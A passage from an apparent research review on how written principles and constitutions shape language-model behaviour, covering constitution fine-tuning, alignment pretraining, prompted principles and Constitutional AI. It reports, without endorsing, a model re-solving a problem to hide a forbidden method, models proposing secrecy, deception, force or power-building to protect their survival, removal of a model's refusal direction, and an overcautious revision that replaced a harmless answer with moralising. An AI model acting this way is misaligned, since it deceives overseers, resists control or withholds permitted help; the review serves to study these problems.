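The broad sets covered many kinds of harm. Each narrow set had 500 safety examples, either all about harassment or all about illegal acts. The team screened out chemical and biological content from the harassment examples and misinformation from the illegal-acts examples, so that it could test each narrow model on a kind of harm absent from its safety training. The helpful-only model had given harmful answers 97.6% of the time on chemical and biological harm and 90.7% of the time on misinformation. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers after training.

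| Constitution | All requests, broad training | All requests, harassment training | All requests, illegal-acts training | Chemical and biological requests, harassment training | Misinformation requests, illegal-acts training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist | 7.8 | 18.5 | 13.3 | 31.9 | 24.4 |
| Deontological | 6.3 | 22.8 | 10.2 | 36.7 | 15.2 |
| Virtuous | 4.4 | 22.0 | 9.5 | 44.3 | 13.3 |
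| Subordinate | 15.8 | 35.8 | 19.4 | 44.3 | 28.9 |

Every narrow model was far safer than the helpful-only model, including on the kind of harm missing from its own safety examples. The Virtuous constitution produced the safest model after broad training, but the Consequentialist one did so after training on harassment alone. Del Pinal and colleagues conclude that developers should test a constitution on unfamiliar cases as well as familiar ones.

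To check whether the models had only become more cautious, whatever their constitution, the team asked them whether they would say each of 360 statements about ethics. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged which moral view the answers supported. The broad Consequentialist model's answers supported the utilitarian view on 82% of the relevant items, up from 61% for the helpful-only model, and the duty-based view on 13%, down from 63%. The narrow Deontological models' answers supported the duty-based view on 96% and 94% of the relevant items, but the broad Deontological model stayed at 63%.

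The other two constitutions had less clear effects. The Virtuous models barely changed, because the helpful-only model already sided with virtue ethics on 93% of those items. The broad Subordinate model deferred to authority on 33% of items, compared with 57% for the helpful-only model, largely because it hedged on everything, though the narrow versions deferred somewhat more often. Del Pinal and colleagues conclude that their models acquire the expected characters, but the evidence is strong for only two of the four.

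Some of the competence may also have come from Hermes. The small model never had to apply a constitution itself, because it learned from answers in which Hermes, a model more than fifty times its size, had already done so. Those answers were full of each theory's vocabulary. The Deontological refusals, for example, mention "inviolable dignity" and people as "merely means", so a model could do well on the ethics statements by repeating such phrases.

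Copying less easily explains the results on unfamiliar harms. Hermes's harassment examples contained nothing about chemical weapons, so the small model needed some earlier basis for treating the two alike, and pretraining is the likely source. But the similarity it used may have been crude. HarmBench contains only harmful requests, so a low score does not show that a model can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones that sound similar.

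### Changing how AI systems appear in the training text

Human writing has far more examples of people misleading one another than of an AI system calmly accepting that its developers will switch it off. The best-known fictional AI facing shutdown, HAL 9000, kills most of its crew. A model trained on this writing may imitate HAL when it is given the role of "an AI assistant". In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such portrayals affect a model's behavior by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varying only the text about AI.

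The baseline model trained on 550 billion tokens of unfiltered text. A second model trained on text with most discussion of AI filtered out, which removed about 9% of the documents. Two more models trained on the unfiltered text plus machine-written articles, stories and papers, which made up about 1% of the total. One model's added documents showed AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations, and the other's showed them behaving badly. Both sets also explained why the AI had rejected the alternative.

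The test had 4,174 questions, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it faithful to the developers' specification or secretly loyal to the AI's own values. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from articles and textbooks on AI safety. The added documents covered scenarios like those in the article questions, while the textbook questions had no matching documents. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices before any post-training.

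| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45 | 40 |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31 | 22 |
| Unfiltered, with documents about badly behaved AI | 51 | 40 |
| Unfiltered, with documents about well-behaved AI | 9 | 6 |

The good examples had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to the textbook questions. The small effect of the bad examples did not carry over. Guessing would produce 50%, so the baseline model's 45% is weak evidence that it had learned any consistent pattern of how an AI behaves. The filtered model had learned little about AI, yet it chose the aligned option on more than two-thirds of the article questions. General human norms may have been enough to favour that option, although its wording may also have revealed that it was the aligned one.

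All the models then had the same post-training. When prompted to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the baseline model still chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model with good examples. The model with bad examples also did better than the baseline. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has learned to represent it. Adding the good examples late also worked. When the team added them only in the final 1% of base training, the model made 15.2% misaligned choices after post-training, compared with 13.2% when they added them throughout.

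All of these models trained on ordinary human writing about honesty, loyalty and betrayal. The team changed only what the text suggested an AI would do, so the differences probably reflect which character the models associated with "AI assistant" more than how well they understood the moral terms. The good character was not very robust, since the added documents did not protect models from emergent misalignment. Anthropic also trains Claude on stories and documents about how Claude should behave.

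The study has other limits. The models are small, the team trained each version only once, and choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well through a long task. The documents also resemble worked cases, since they describe in the third person what an AI does in a situation and explain why. They may therefore count as practice in a narrower sense than human text in general does.

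### Whether exposure is enough

Cosmos Institute argues that because pretraining instils norms, we should expect language models to be partly aligned by default, and that post-training selects from what is already there. It admits that this view can look impossible to refute, since defenders could credit pretraining for good behaviour and dismiss bad behaviour as unrepresentative. It therefore names results that would count against the view, such as a system that was trained without any human-generated content but was as easy to align as a language model. The agent in Read to Fight Monsters is some evidence that this would be difficult, since it had seen human language only in the game's own texts and needed 250 million time steps to become mediocre at following a page of rules.

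The essay also raises the most serious objection to its own view, that modelling norms is different from being subject to them. Being able to play both a saint and a villain does not make an actor a saint. Cosmos Institute replies that a model able to simulate both roles has still learned the structure that makes post-training work. That seems right, but it implies that pretraining alone does not determine which role the model takes.

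The helpful-only model of Del Pinal and colleagues closely fits Ryle's distinction between giving good advice and behaving well. It sided with virtue ethics on 93% of the relevant items, which include statements about striving to be honest and compassionate. About half the items required it to reject a statement, so it was not simply agreeing with everything. Yet it gave harmful answers to 92% of HarmBench requests.

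A small amount of further training closed most of the gap, at least on HarmBench. Training on 500 safety examples mixed with 500 ordinary ones cut harmful answers from 92% to between 4% and 16%. The safety examples were worked cases, so one could argue that the model needed practice in acting. But so few examples could hardly have taught it what harm is. It is more plausible that they taught it to act on what it had already learned.

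This may not hold for harder tasks. An essay from Cosmos Institute discusses Anthropic's report on its Mythos model from April 2026. In rare cases, Mythos reached an answer by a forbidden method, then solved the problem again by a permitted one to avoid detection. To do this, it had to recognise that the rule covered what it had done, so it could apply the rule but broke it anyway. The essay describes this as the kind of corner-cutting people do under pressure. If so, more human text would not obviously help, because it contains many examples of people hiding what they did.

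## Principles given in the prompt

A pretrained model can apply many concepts, and a developer can try to direct that ability by putting a principle in the prompt. If nobody trained the model on that principle and its weights stay fixed, it can rely only on the prompt and its existing abilities. Prompting is therefore the most direct test of whether written principles can guide a system without practice in applying them.

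### The steps from a principle to an answer

Suppose a veterinary charity gives its chatbot two principles, "Do not mislead the user" and "Do not add to a grieving owner's distress". A bereaved owner then asks whether they could have done something differently. The model has to recognise that honesty is at stake, although the owner never mentions it, and decide whether a comforting half-truth counts as misleading. It has to compare its draft with the principles and identify that "nothing could have been done" breaks the first. Because a candid reply may hurt, it also has to resolve the conflict between the two principles and rewrite the draft to be both true and kind.

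The prompt can define "mislead", but the model must still apply the definition. The prompt can also rank honesty above other principles, but this doesn't help a model that fails to notice when they conflict. Comparing and rewriting depend almost entirely on skills the model already has.

### Reflect

In *Reflect*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) turned most of these steps into a procedure that requires no training. A model receives a constitution with the user's message, writes a draft, and rates the draft from 1 to 5 on each principle. If every rating is at least 3, the user gets the draft. Otherwise the model writes a critique and then a revised answer, with the constitution, the draft and the ratings in its input.

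The team wrote two constitutions, one with twelve principles and one with ten, using principles that developers were unlikely to have trained the models on. One principle requires the model to include a historical parallel from a non-Western context, and another requires it to include major events from U.S. history. The team tested each constitution on 500 prompts from a different set of adversarial conversations. GPT-4.1, a stronger model than those under test, scored every answer on every principle, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a violation. The table gives the percentage of violations.

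| Model | Twelve principles, draft | Twelve principles, after Reflect | Ten principles, draft | Ten principles, after Reflect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 7.7 | 3.5 | 10.4 | 2.0 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 47.3 | 13.3 | 16.9 | 6.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.0 | 2.9 | 13.8 | 7.7 |

For GPT-4.1 Mini, most of the improvement came before any critique. Its average score on the twelve principles was 1.68 with no principles in the prompt, 4.55 for drafts written with them, and 4.65 after Reflect. The first score is so low because hardly anyone mentions non-Western history without being asked. An answer can also satisfy many of these principles just by mentioning something, and Bell and colleagues suspect that GPT-4.1 favoured answers that listed the principles explicitly. GPT-4.1's verdicts on violations agreed with those of human raters 81% to 89% of the time, about as often as the raters agreed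 with each other.

Two of the published examples show what the procedure misses. In one, a parent wants to motivate a child to do chores. Mistral-7B drafted a sensible checklist, rated it 1 for U.S. history, and added that families had to work together during the Great Depression. It applied the principle correctly, but the procedure didn't have it consider whether the parent would want this. In the other, Claude Haiku drafted advice on taking lecture notes that briefly mentioned the Industrial Revolution, and rated the draft low for local resources. The revision added campus learning centres but dropped the Industrial Revolution, which was the only history in the answer.

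Reflect works partly because models are better at spotting a violation in a finished answer than at avoiding it while writing. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) offers some support from outside ethics. It found that GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 15.7% of questions correctly, yet a much stronger model agreed with 95.3% of its verdicts on answers. However, an agreement rate can be misleadingly high if most answers deserve the same verdict. In Reflect, the models also flagged violations where GPT-4.1 found none.

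All three models had already learned to follow instructions, so they had long practice in acting on text of this kind. Reflect therefore shows that a model can follow a principle it has not practised, but not that it can do so without any practice in following principles. Earlier training also limited what the prompt could achieve. When the team replaced "harmlessness" with "harmfulness" in a short constitution, the model's answers became more combative, but it still did not comply with the truly harmful requests. Its average harmlessness score fell only from 4.95 to 4.68.

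### When the prompt redefines a word

Reflect mostly used words in their ordinary senses. Giving a familiar word a new meaning is a harder test of interpretation, because a model that relies on the meaning it learned in training will get the wrong answer.

Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, had models classify text using labels defined in the prompt, then swapped the definitions. They measured agreement with the original labels on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. When the task was to decide whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, GPT-4 scored 0.83 with the correct definitions and 0.74 on average with swapped ones. A model that followed the swapped definitions faithfully would have scored below zero, so GPT-4 was mostly ignoring them. Its score fell more on specialised tasks, from 0.35 to 0.17 on mental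 health posts and from 0.42 to 0.27 on hate speech.

Newer models follow the prompt much more reliably. In *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, Wu and Xiao (2026) tested models on 1,244 questions in which the prompt gives a word a new meaning. GPT-6-astra followed the new meaning 99.8% of the time and GPT-5.6-terra 95.0%, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so only 63.0% of the time. Without the redefinition, both GPT models used the ordinary meaning about 98% of the time, so the redefinition changed almost all of their answers.

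Wu and Xiao also tested whether the information came from the text. They invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group and wrote questions that depended on them. An earlier DeepSeek model answered 70% correctly without definitions and 97% with them. The model could not work out the company-specific meanings by reflection. When it wrote its own definitions from general knowledge, it answered only 71% correctly, because it corrected 86 errors but introduced 79 new ones.

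Real contracts were harder, and definitions fixed only about half of the errors there. Some of the remaining errors may be faults in the test, since two models that checked a sample of 20 contract questions both supported the official answer on only 13. But even with a definition, the reader may still have to work out how it applies. One distribution agreement limits "Trademarks" to the names in an exhibit, and another clause requires the distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. The reader has to connect the two passages to see that a similar name outside the exhibit need not be reported.

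Models are far worse at detecting when they lack a definition. On ordinary words with new meanings, the DeepSeek model's stated confidence was no better than chance at separating wrong answers from right ones, and disagreement among ten repeated answers was barely better. A developer who uses "harm" in a special sense without explaining it can't count on the model to request a definition.

Background knowledge can also hide gaps in a definition. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) asked models to judge definitions, some of which the researchers had made false, for instance by deleting a crucial qualifier. In 78 cases, the reasoning versions of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 both accepted a false definition that at least one non-reasoning model rejected. In some of these cases, the models had filled in missing information from what they already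 knew. Filling gaps this way probably helps models understand a short principle, but it makes them poor at telling a developer that the wording is incomplete.

### Defining a concept and applying it

A model that can explain a principle correctly may still apply it badly. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) measured this gap on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. For example, GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme, failed to complete a poem that way, and then recognised that its words did not rhyme.

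The argument is based on how exams work. Let f* be the correct interpretation of a concept, which sorts every possible example into valid and invalid, and let S be a small set of questions. S is a good exam for people if f* is the only human interpretation that gives the correct answer to every question in S, so a person who passes must understand the concept. But a model may misunderstand in ways that no person does, so it could answer every question in S correctly and still differ from f* on other examples. Mancoridis and colleagues treat a correct definition as this kind of exam.

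The seven models tested defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When they defined a concept correctly, their reported failure rates were 0.55 for classifying examples, 0.40 for writing new ones and 0.40 for editing them. The classification rate is doubled so that guessing would score 1, which means the models actually classified about 27% of examples wrongly.

A LessWrong post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that the doubling makes the results look worse than they are. The post halves all three rates, although the team had doubled only the one for classification. It also objects that the psychology examples came from 40 responses on a Reddit forum about overreacting, and that the study has no human baseline. This last objection is the most damaging, because students often memorise definitions that they can't use. The argument assumes that no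 one is like Ryle's stupid chess player, who recites every maxim and plays badly.

The study still shows that, for models of that period, defining a concept well was weak evidence of being able to apply it well, whether or not people do any better. In a separate test, models wrote an example or a non-example of a concept, then judged in a fresh conversation which it was. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, but o3-mini, which reasons at length before answering, did so less than 2% of the time. A model that often contradicts itself in this way would be unreliable at Reflect's self-evaluation step.

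Conversely, a model can give the right answer without applying the rule. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, gave open models an explicit procedure for adding two numbers: add the last digits and the carry, write down the result, remove those digits and repeat. The models had to show every step. Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but it carried out the procedure correctly in only 24 of those. On 35-digit sums, it got 39 right, and Llama-3.1-70B got none.

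Barman and colleagues connect these failures with Kripke's sceptical argument about addition. But the rule was in the prompt, and a person who understood it perfectly could also lose track after thirty carries. The five-digit result matters more for written principles. If a model with "do not mislead" in its prompt answers the pet owner candidly, it may be following the principle, or it might have answered candidly without it. The only way to find out is to remove or change the principle and compare the answers.

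### One rule, one case, two verdicts

Unlike arithmetic problems, many questions about whether a response follows a principle have no agreed answer. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) borrowed methods from law to study how much a verdict depends on a model's reading of the rule. Five open models judged whether answers in real chatbot conversations complied with each of 56 principles from an earlier constitution for Claude. For 20 of the principles, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations.

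The team then told the models how to interpret the rules, using twelve strategies adapted from those judges use on statutes. A narrow reading stays close to the literal text, and a broad one follows the rule's apparent purpose. Changing the strategy could reverse a model's verdict on the same rule and conversation. When the narrow and broad readings led to opposite verdicts, the models' default verdicts usually matched the broad one, but this varied by model and rule. If a constitution doesn't specify a strategy, the model's interpretation therefore depends on habits it acquired in training.

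Naming a strategy generally made the five models agree more but did not eliminate disagreement. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", only a few strategies helped. The regress argument would predict this, since an instruction to read broadly is also text that a model has to interpret.

Rewording worked better. To measure disagreement, He and colleagues used the entropy of the verdicts,

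H = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y),

where p(y) is the share of interpreters who reach verdict y. H is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if they split evenly between yes and no. With twelve interpreters, one dissenter gives about 0.41. That was also the average for the rule "minimize overall threats to humanity" when a single model judged cases under all twelve strategies. After the team changed the rule to "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity", the average fell to 0.03.

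Some rewordings may have worked because they required less. One original rule requires a response to "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery, while the revision only forbids promoting or condoning them. A cake recipe clearly satisfies the revision, but it is unclear whether it satisfies the original. Much of the disagreement may therefore have been about whether a rule was relevant. The researchers probably added to this problem when they adapted the principles. Anthropic had written them for choosing the better of two answers, where a principle about torture does no harm if neither answer involves it. The researchers turned them into requirements for every response.

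### Definitions hundreds of lines long

A developer could try to fill the gaps in a short rule by writing down every ruling that an experienced judge would make. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, did this at Cisco for three categories of harmful content: harassment, hate speech and nonviolent crime. Their definition of harassment runs to more than 300 lines, with required elements, decision logic, exclusions and worked examples. It specifies, for instance, whether criticism of a public figure's work counts as harassment. When models from different companies labeled a conversation differently, an AI tool traced the difference to a passage in the definition and proposed a change for a person to approve.

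GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 disagreed about whether a user intended harassment in 24.1 of every 1,000 real chatbot conversations when given a one-paragraph definition, and in 1.0 when given the full document. The largest reduction in disagreement, between Opus and GPT-5.4 Mini, was 57-fold.

The models also agreed with each other more than trained people did. Three human annotators and three frontier models applied the same document to 392 conversations from HarmBench. On nonviolent crime, the people were not unanimous 30% of the time, compared with 8% for the models. The rates were much closer for harassment, at 4.3% and 3.8%. Berlin and Swanda examined the cases where the human majority differed from the model majority. They found that the human annotators often chose a neighbouring category, or reacted to alarming words, such as a death threat with no identifiable target, without working through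 the decision logic.

The three models could have agreed because they shared a misreading, so their agreement doesn't establish accuracy. But for this task, a long enough text replaced much of the judgment that annotators would otherwise have to develop through training, because its writers had supplied that judgment in advance as specific rulings. The models still had to be able to apply those rulings. GPT-5.4 Nano, a much smaller model, received the same document and did worse. In 93% of its disagreements with Opus, it had flagged a harmless conversation. It tended to react to harmful keywords and skip the exclusions that followed, so it treated fictional characters as real targets and discussions of stereotypes as hate speech.

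Even the frontier models disagreed in 191 instances. In most of those that the researchers checked by hand, each model cited a different but real provision of the document. A person could choose between the provisions only by deciding how suspicious to be of the user, which the document did not specify. Berlin and Swanda had tried to specify this by adding a level of caution, such as "high" or "moderate", to each definition, but the models then disagreed about what these levels required.

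## Constitutional AI: principles used to criticise and rank answers

A model with a principle in its prompt has to apply it again in every case. A developer can instead have a model apply the principles during training, then train an assistant on that model's output. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues introduced this method at Anthropic in *Constitutional AI* (2022). According to *Living constitutions* (2026), Anthropic has since used it for every Claude model. Other developers have adopted the method with their own principles. For example, the Swiss AI Initiative aligned Apertus using principles derived from Swiss constitutional values (*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, 2026).

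The finished assistant may never have received the principles, so to explain its competence, we have to examine the models that applied them during training.

### Criticising and revising answers

The team started with a model that Anthropic had already trained on human feedback to be helpful, but not to be harmless. They gave it 182,831 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. Crowdworkers had written 42,496 of these, and a base model had generated the rest. In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The team then gives the same model a fixed instruction to identify ways in which its answer is harmful, unethical or illegal, and it writes that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. They then instruct it to rewrite the answer to remove the harmful content, and the new answer advises against hacking.

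The team wrote sixteen principles, each consisting of an instruction to criticise an answer and an instruction to revise it. Every prompt went through four rounds of critique and revision, with a randomly drawn principle in each. The model sometimes wrote a critique when it should have written a revision, so the team added worked examples of both to its input.

In this stage, the helpful model applies the principles. It had not been trained on human labels for harm, but it had a great deal of practice in following instructions through training on human feedback.

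The team then discarded the principles and critiques and fine-tuned a base model on about 730,000 pairs of prompts and revised answers. This training data included the wifi case only as a prompt with an answer to imitate. The team also mixed in ordinary answers from the helpful model so that the new model would stay useful.

### Turning a comparison into a reward

Next, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate feedback model receives the conversation, the two answers marked A and B, and a principle for choosing between them. A program again draws the principle at random from a set of sixteen. One principle is to choose what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". In the basic version, the program reads the probabilities the feedback model gives to A and B, instead of having it write out a verdict.

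Suppose the case is the bereaved pet owner's question and the principle is to choose the less misleading answer. Answer A claims that nothing could have been done, and answer B is candid and kind. The feedback model gives "A" a probability of 0.06 and "B" a probability of 0.54, with the other 0.40 spread over irrelevant tokens. Rescaling the two so that they add up to 1 gives

label for B = 0.54 / (0.06 + 0.54) = 0.9,

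and 0.1 for A. This is a soft label, because it preserves the feedback model's degree of confidence. A hard label would be 1 for B and 0 for A.

The preference model then learns from the label. It receives the question with one answer at a time and gives each answer a score, s. The scores imply a probability that B is the better answer,

q = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_B − s_A)),

and training reduces the penalty −0.9 ln q − 0.1 ln(1 − q). The penalty is lowest when q is 0.9, which requires B to score ln 9, or about 2.2, more than A. With a hard label, the penalty would keep falling as the gap widened, so training would push the scores further and further apart. Bai and colleagues found that soft labels worked much better.

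The preference model doesn't receive the principle, so it has to learn from 182,831 such comparisons what the better answers have in common. The team also trained it on 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, then used its score as the reward for training the assistant.

In this stage only the feedback model applied the principles. It was usually a base model, which had not been trained to follow instructions or avoid harm. Its input contained a few worked examples of the labelling task, but otherwise it could rely only on pretraining. This is some of the better evidence that a principle can guide a system with no practice beyond pretraining on human text and a few examples. The task was easy, though, because picking the better of two answers takes less skill than writing a good one. On an earlier set of 221 comparisons covering helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, models could already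 pick the better answer well over 90% of the time.

The team also tried having the helpful model reason in writing before choosing. This improved its choices, but once it had written down which answer was better, it gave that answer a probability close to 1. The assistant then learned to give extreme responses. The team fixed this by limiting every label to between 0.4 and 0.6. In the pet owner's case, a label of 0.99 would become 0.6, and the target gap in scores would shrink from 4.6 to 0.4.

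Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistants more harmless than assistants trained on human labels for harm. They rarely dodged questions and usually explained any objections. But too much training made them harsh or formulaic. When someone asked whether white people are superior to other races, one assistant rejected the idea and then added, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are."

An assistant trained this way can act on a principle that it could not recite, whereas under Reflect the model has to consult the constitution for every answer. The drawback of training is that a developer who changes a principle has to generate new labels and train the assistant again, although no person has to do the labelling. Some later projects use the constitution more directly to set the reward. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), for example, a judge model applies the constitution during reinforcement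 learning and supplies the reward itself.

### Revisions that improve despite bad critiques

Bai and colleagues tested whether the written critiques were necessary by having models revise their answers without them. A preference model trained on human judgments then scored the revisions for harmlessness. Critiques raised the scores of the smaller models but made no noticeable difference for the large ones. The team also read critiques by their largest model, which had 52 billion parameters, and found many of them inaccurate or overstated, though the revisions were still generally less harmful than the original answers.

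In one example, a user asks for advice on stealing from a grocery store, and the model provides it. The first critique correctly states that the answer encourages theft, and the first revision advises against stealing and suggests food banks. The second critique describes this revision as perfect. The fourth critique is written as if the model were talking to young children, for no apparent reason, and says that mentioning the law may be too intense for them. The fourth revision therefore drops the point about illegality, but it still discourages theft and mentions help with groceries.

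A bad critique may do little damage because the instruction to revise also names the kinds of harm to remove, so the model can apply the principle directly. Also, for prompts such as a request for help with stealing, almost any change towards refusing makes the answer less harmful, even if the model makes it for the wrong reason. But if the model mistook candour for cruelty when critiquing its answer to the pet owner, it could replace a true answer with a comforting false one.

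The content of the individual principles also seemed to matter little. Using more of them did not noticeably change how harmless the revisions were, though the team thought it made them more varied. This would make sense if the principles mainly directed the model to a concept of harm it already had. When a principle concerns something like harm or honesty, it is hard to separate what the principle adds from what the model already does. The constitutions in *It's Just a Small Weapon* therefore include a rule to prefer certain cheeses, because the effect of training is easier to track with that rule than with one about honesty that the model already partly followed.

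Self-criticism looked much less promising on other tasks. In *Critique Ability of Large Language Models*, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2023) had models judge answers to mathematics, programming and factual questions. Only large models did noticeably better than guessing, and models had particular trouble judging their own answers. The researchers suggest this is because a model able to see a flaw would presumably have avoided it.

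This reasoning applies poorly to the helpful model that recommended a hacking app. Its training had rewarded helpfulness, so it could give a harmful answer even though it was able to recognise hacking as wrong. The instruction to criticise its answer made it use that ability, whereas a model that gets a sum wrong because it can't do the arithmetic has no such ability to use.

### Small models as their own critics

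If the method depends on what the critic can already do, it should work worse with weaker critics. Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, tried it on Llama 3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters. Zhang fine-tuned the model to follow instructions, then had it criticise and revise its own answers to harmful questions, and trained it on about 10,000 of the results. Zhang then used GPT-4o to compare answers and trained Llama on 5,000 of GPT-4o's preferences, without a separate preference model.

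The share of harmful requests that succeeded fell by about 41%, from 71% to 42%. The average score on a test of ordinary conversation fell by 9.8%, from 6.05 to 5.46 out of 10, mostly because the score for the second turn dropped by one point. The model also showed signs of collapse, a deterioration that can occur when a model trains on machine-generated text. It would finish an answer, wish the user a great day with a smiley, and then repeat variations of that farewell many times.

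Zhang concludes that self-improvement, like reasoning, may emerge only in larger models. But the experiment does not isolate competence in applying the principles, because a model can understand why an answer is harmful and still produce untidy text. Zhang traced the repetition to the revised answers, many of which contained strings of repeated emojis that Llama imitated, and thinks that cleaning the data first would help. Zhang also did not train a larger model on the same revisions, and such a model might have collapsed too.

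Llama also showed signs of weak judgment. When a user asked who the most effective bank robbers in history were, it gave a list beginning with John Dillinger. Its critique identified nothing offensive but raised the concern that the list might glorify robbers, and the revision replaced the list with remarks about the seriousness of crime. Revisions like this make a model appear less harmful but also make it less useful.

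Llama's improvement also depended on GPT-4o, which had applied the principles in the second stage. This is a common complication. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) discusses evidence that many of the gains from AI feedback may come from using a critic much stronger than the model being trained. Del Pinal and colleagues, who also used a much larger critic, point out that a test of self-improvement would need the same model in both roles.

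In *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, Chacón Menke and Tan (2025) tested four small models, including a version of Llama that had learned to reason from the output of DeepSeek-R1. These models would normally refuse harmful requests, so the pair first removed a direction in each model's internal activity that produces refusals. They then prompted each model, without any fine-tuning, to answer 90 requests from HarmBench, criticise its own answers and revise them.

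The two Llama-based models reduced harm the most, and the DeepSeek version eliminated it in several categories. Gemma and Qwen improved much less. The table shows how each model failed alongside its scores on two tests of moral knowledge, with refusals removed. The first test is multiple-choice. In the second, the model judges whether everyday actions are wrong, and guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Illegal activities, multiple choice (%) | Everyday moral judgments (%) | Usual failure when revising harmful answers |
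|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 77.4 | 56.2 | Missed the harm, or kept it and added warnings |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 83.8 | 59.4 | Noticed the harm but kept it and added warnings |
| Gemma-2-9B | 81.3 | 71.8 | Missed the harm |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.1 | 53.7 | Missed the harm |

The DeepSeek model was best at correcting itself, although it had the lowest score of the four on the multiple-choice test. Qwen could pick out illegal acts from a list of options, but some critiques by the weaker models suggested ways to improve a harmful answer. Chacón Menke and Tan conclude that the models have the relevant safety knowledge but differ in how well they use it in an open-ended critique. They think that reasoning first may have helped the DeepSeek model.

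Removing the refusals may have caused some of these failures. Qwen scored 73.7% on everyday moral judgments before the removal, but afterwards it almost always answered that nothing was wrong. It also lost nine points on grade-school mathematics. The Llama models barely changed. Gemma had the further disadvantage that it could not take the system prompt that cast the other models as ethical evaluators. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a model can fail to use what it knows than that Gemma or Qwen would make poor critics under normal conditions.

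### One general principle or many specific ones

A capable critic might need very little guidance. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested whether a general principle like "do what's best for humanity" could replace a list of specific ones. They studied traits that ordinary harmlessness training had missed, such as a stated desire for power or survival. When asked how it would protect something essential to its survival, one helpful model had proposed secrecy, deception and, if necessary, force.

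The team first wrote four specific principles against each of five such traits. A base model with 175 billion parameters used these principles to choose between pairs of answers, and the team trained a preference model on its choices. The same base model then judged the same pairs using nine wordings of the general idea, one of which was to choose the answer that is "less existentially risky for the human race". The team trained a second preference model on these choices, so the two preference models differed only in the principles used to label their training data.

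The general principle worked nearly as well as the specific ones for some traits. It worked least well on an AI's insistence on its own identity, where the preference model favoured the harmless answer only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is understandable because it is not obvious why such insistence would be bad for humanity.

None of the nine wordings mentions power, so the critic must already have associated a desire for power with danger to people. But some come close to naming the problem, such as one that contrasts humanity's wellbeing with the AI's "personal short-term or long-term interests", which strongly hints at survival and power.

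Another result is harder to attribute to hints. The team used the general principle to train another preference model on 97,706 questions about a broader range of AI traits, then tested it on pairs of answers that differed in ordinary harmfulness, such as toxic language or unethical advice. The new model did better than a preference model trained on human labels of harmfulness, though the new model's questions and principles were not about toxic language.

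Preference models with up to 52 billion parameters learned little about the traits from the general principle, and only the one with 175 billion did well. The same critic, which could interpret the principle, supplied the labels for every model, but the smaller models could not work out from those labels what distinguished the better answers. A model trained on such labels therefore needs considerable ability of its own, even if it never has to read a principle.

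An assistant trained on the general principle, along with human labels for helpfulness, was about as helpful as one trained with the usual constitution and nearly as harmless. It typically answered the survival question by saying that it would not deceive or harm anyone just to survive. The assistant with the usual constitution suggested hiding the essential thing and building up its own power. Training on the general principle without the human labels eventually made the assistant evasive.

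A general principle can also add nothing. In *Evaluating the role of 'Constitutions' for learning from AI feedback* (Redgate, Bean and Mahdi, 2024), Claude 3.5 Sonnet played a doctor interviewing a patient, another copy of the model criticised the interview, and the doctor tried again. The critic had either a detailed guide to communicating with patients, a shorter one about empathy, a bare statement that it was giving feedback to a doctor, or no constitution at all. In comparisons by 215 people, the bare statement did no better than no constitution on any of six measures, presumably because the conversation already showed that the feedback was for a doctor.

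The detailed guide improved how the doctor built a relationship with patients, involved them in decisions and responded to their feelings. It made no clear difference to how well the doctor gathered or explained information, and it did worse than no guide at helping patients manage their treatment. Redgate and colleagues suggest that a model can imitate sympathy by adding sensitive phrases, but that managing an exchange of information takes planning and an understanding of what the patient knows. The study used only two interviews per constitution, and the detailed guide came from the same framework as the raters' questions, which gave it an advantage.

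Together, the two studies suggest that a short principle helps when it directs the critic to a concept it has but would not otherwise use. The principle "good for humanity" did this for a critic comparing answers about survival, but telling a critic that a doctor is a doctor did not.

### Who decides what the principle means

Kundu and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves the meaning of "good for humanity" to the AI. They expect its interpretation to depend in some complex way on the pretraining data, and to vary with language and era. One possible example is that their assistants, when asked whether they would say that "we should welcome immigrants into our country", replied that an AI should not express opinions on such matters. The nine wordings do not mention political neutrality, and another reader could easily think that humanity would benefit from an AI that shares its opinions.

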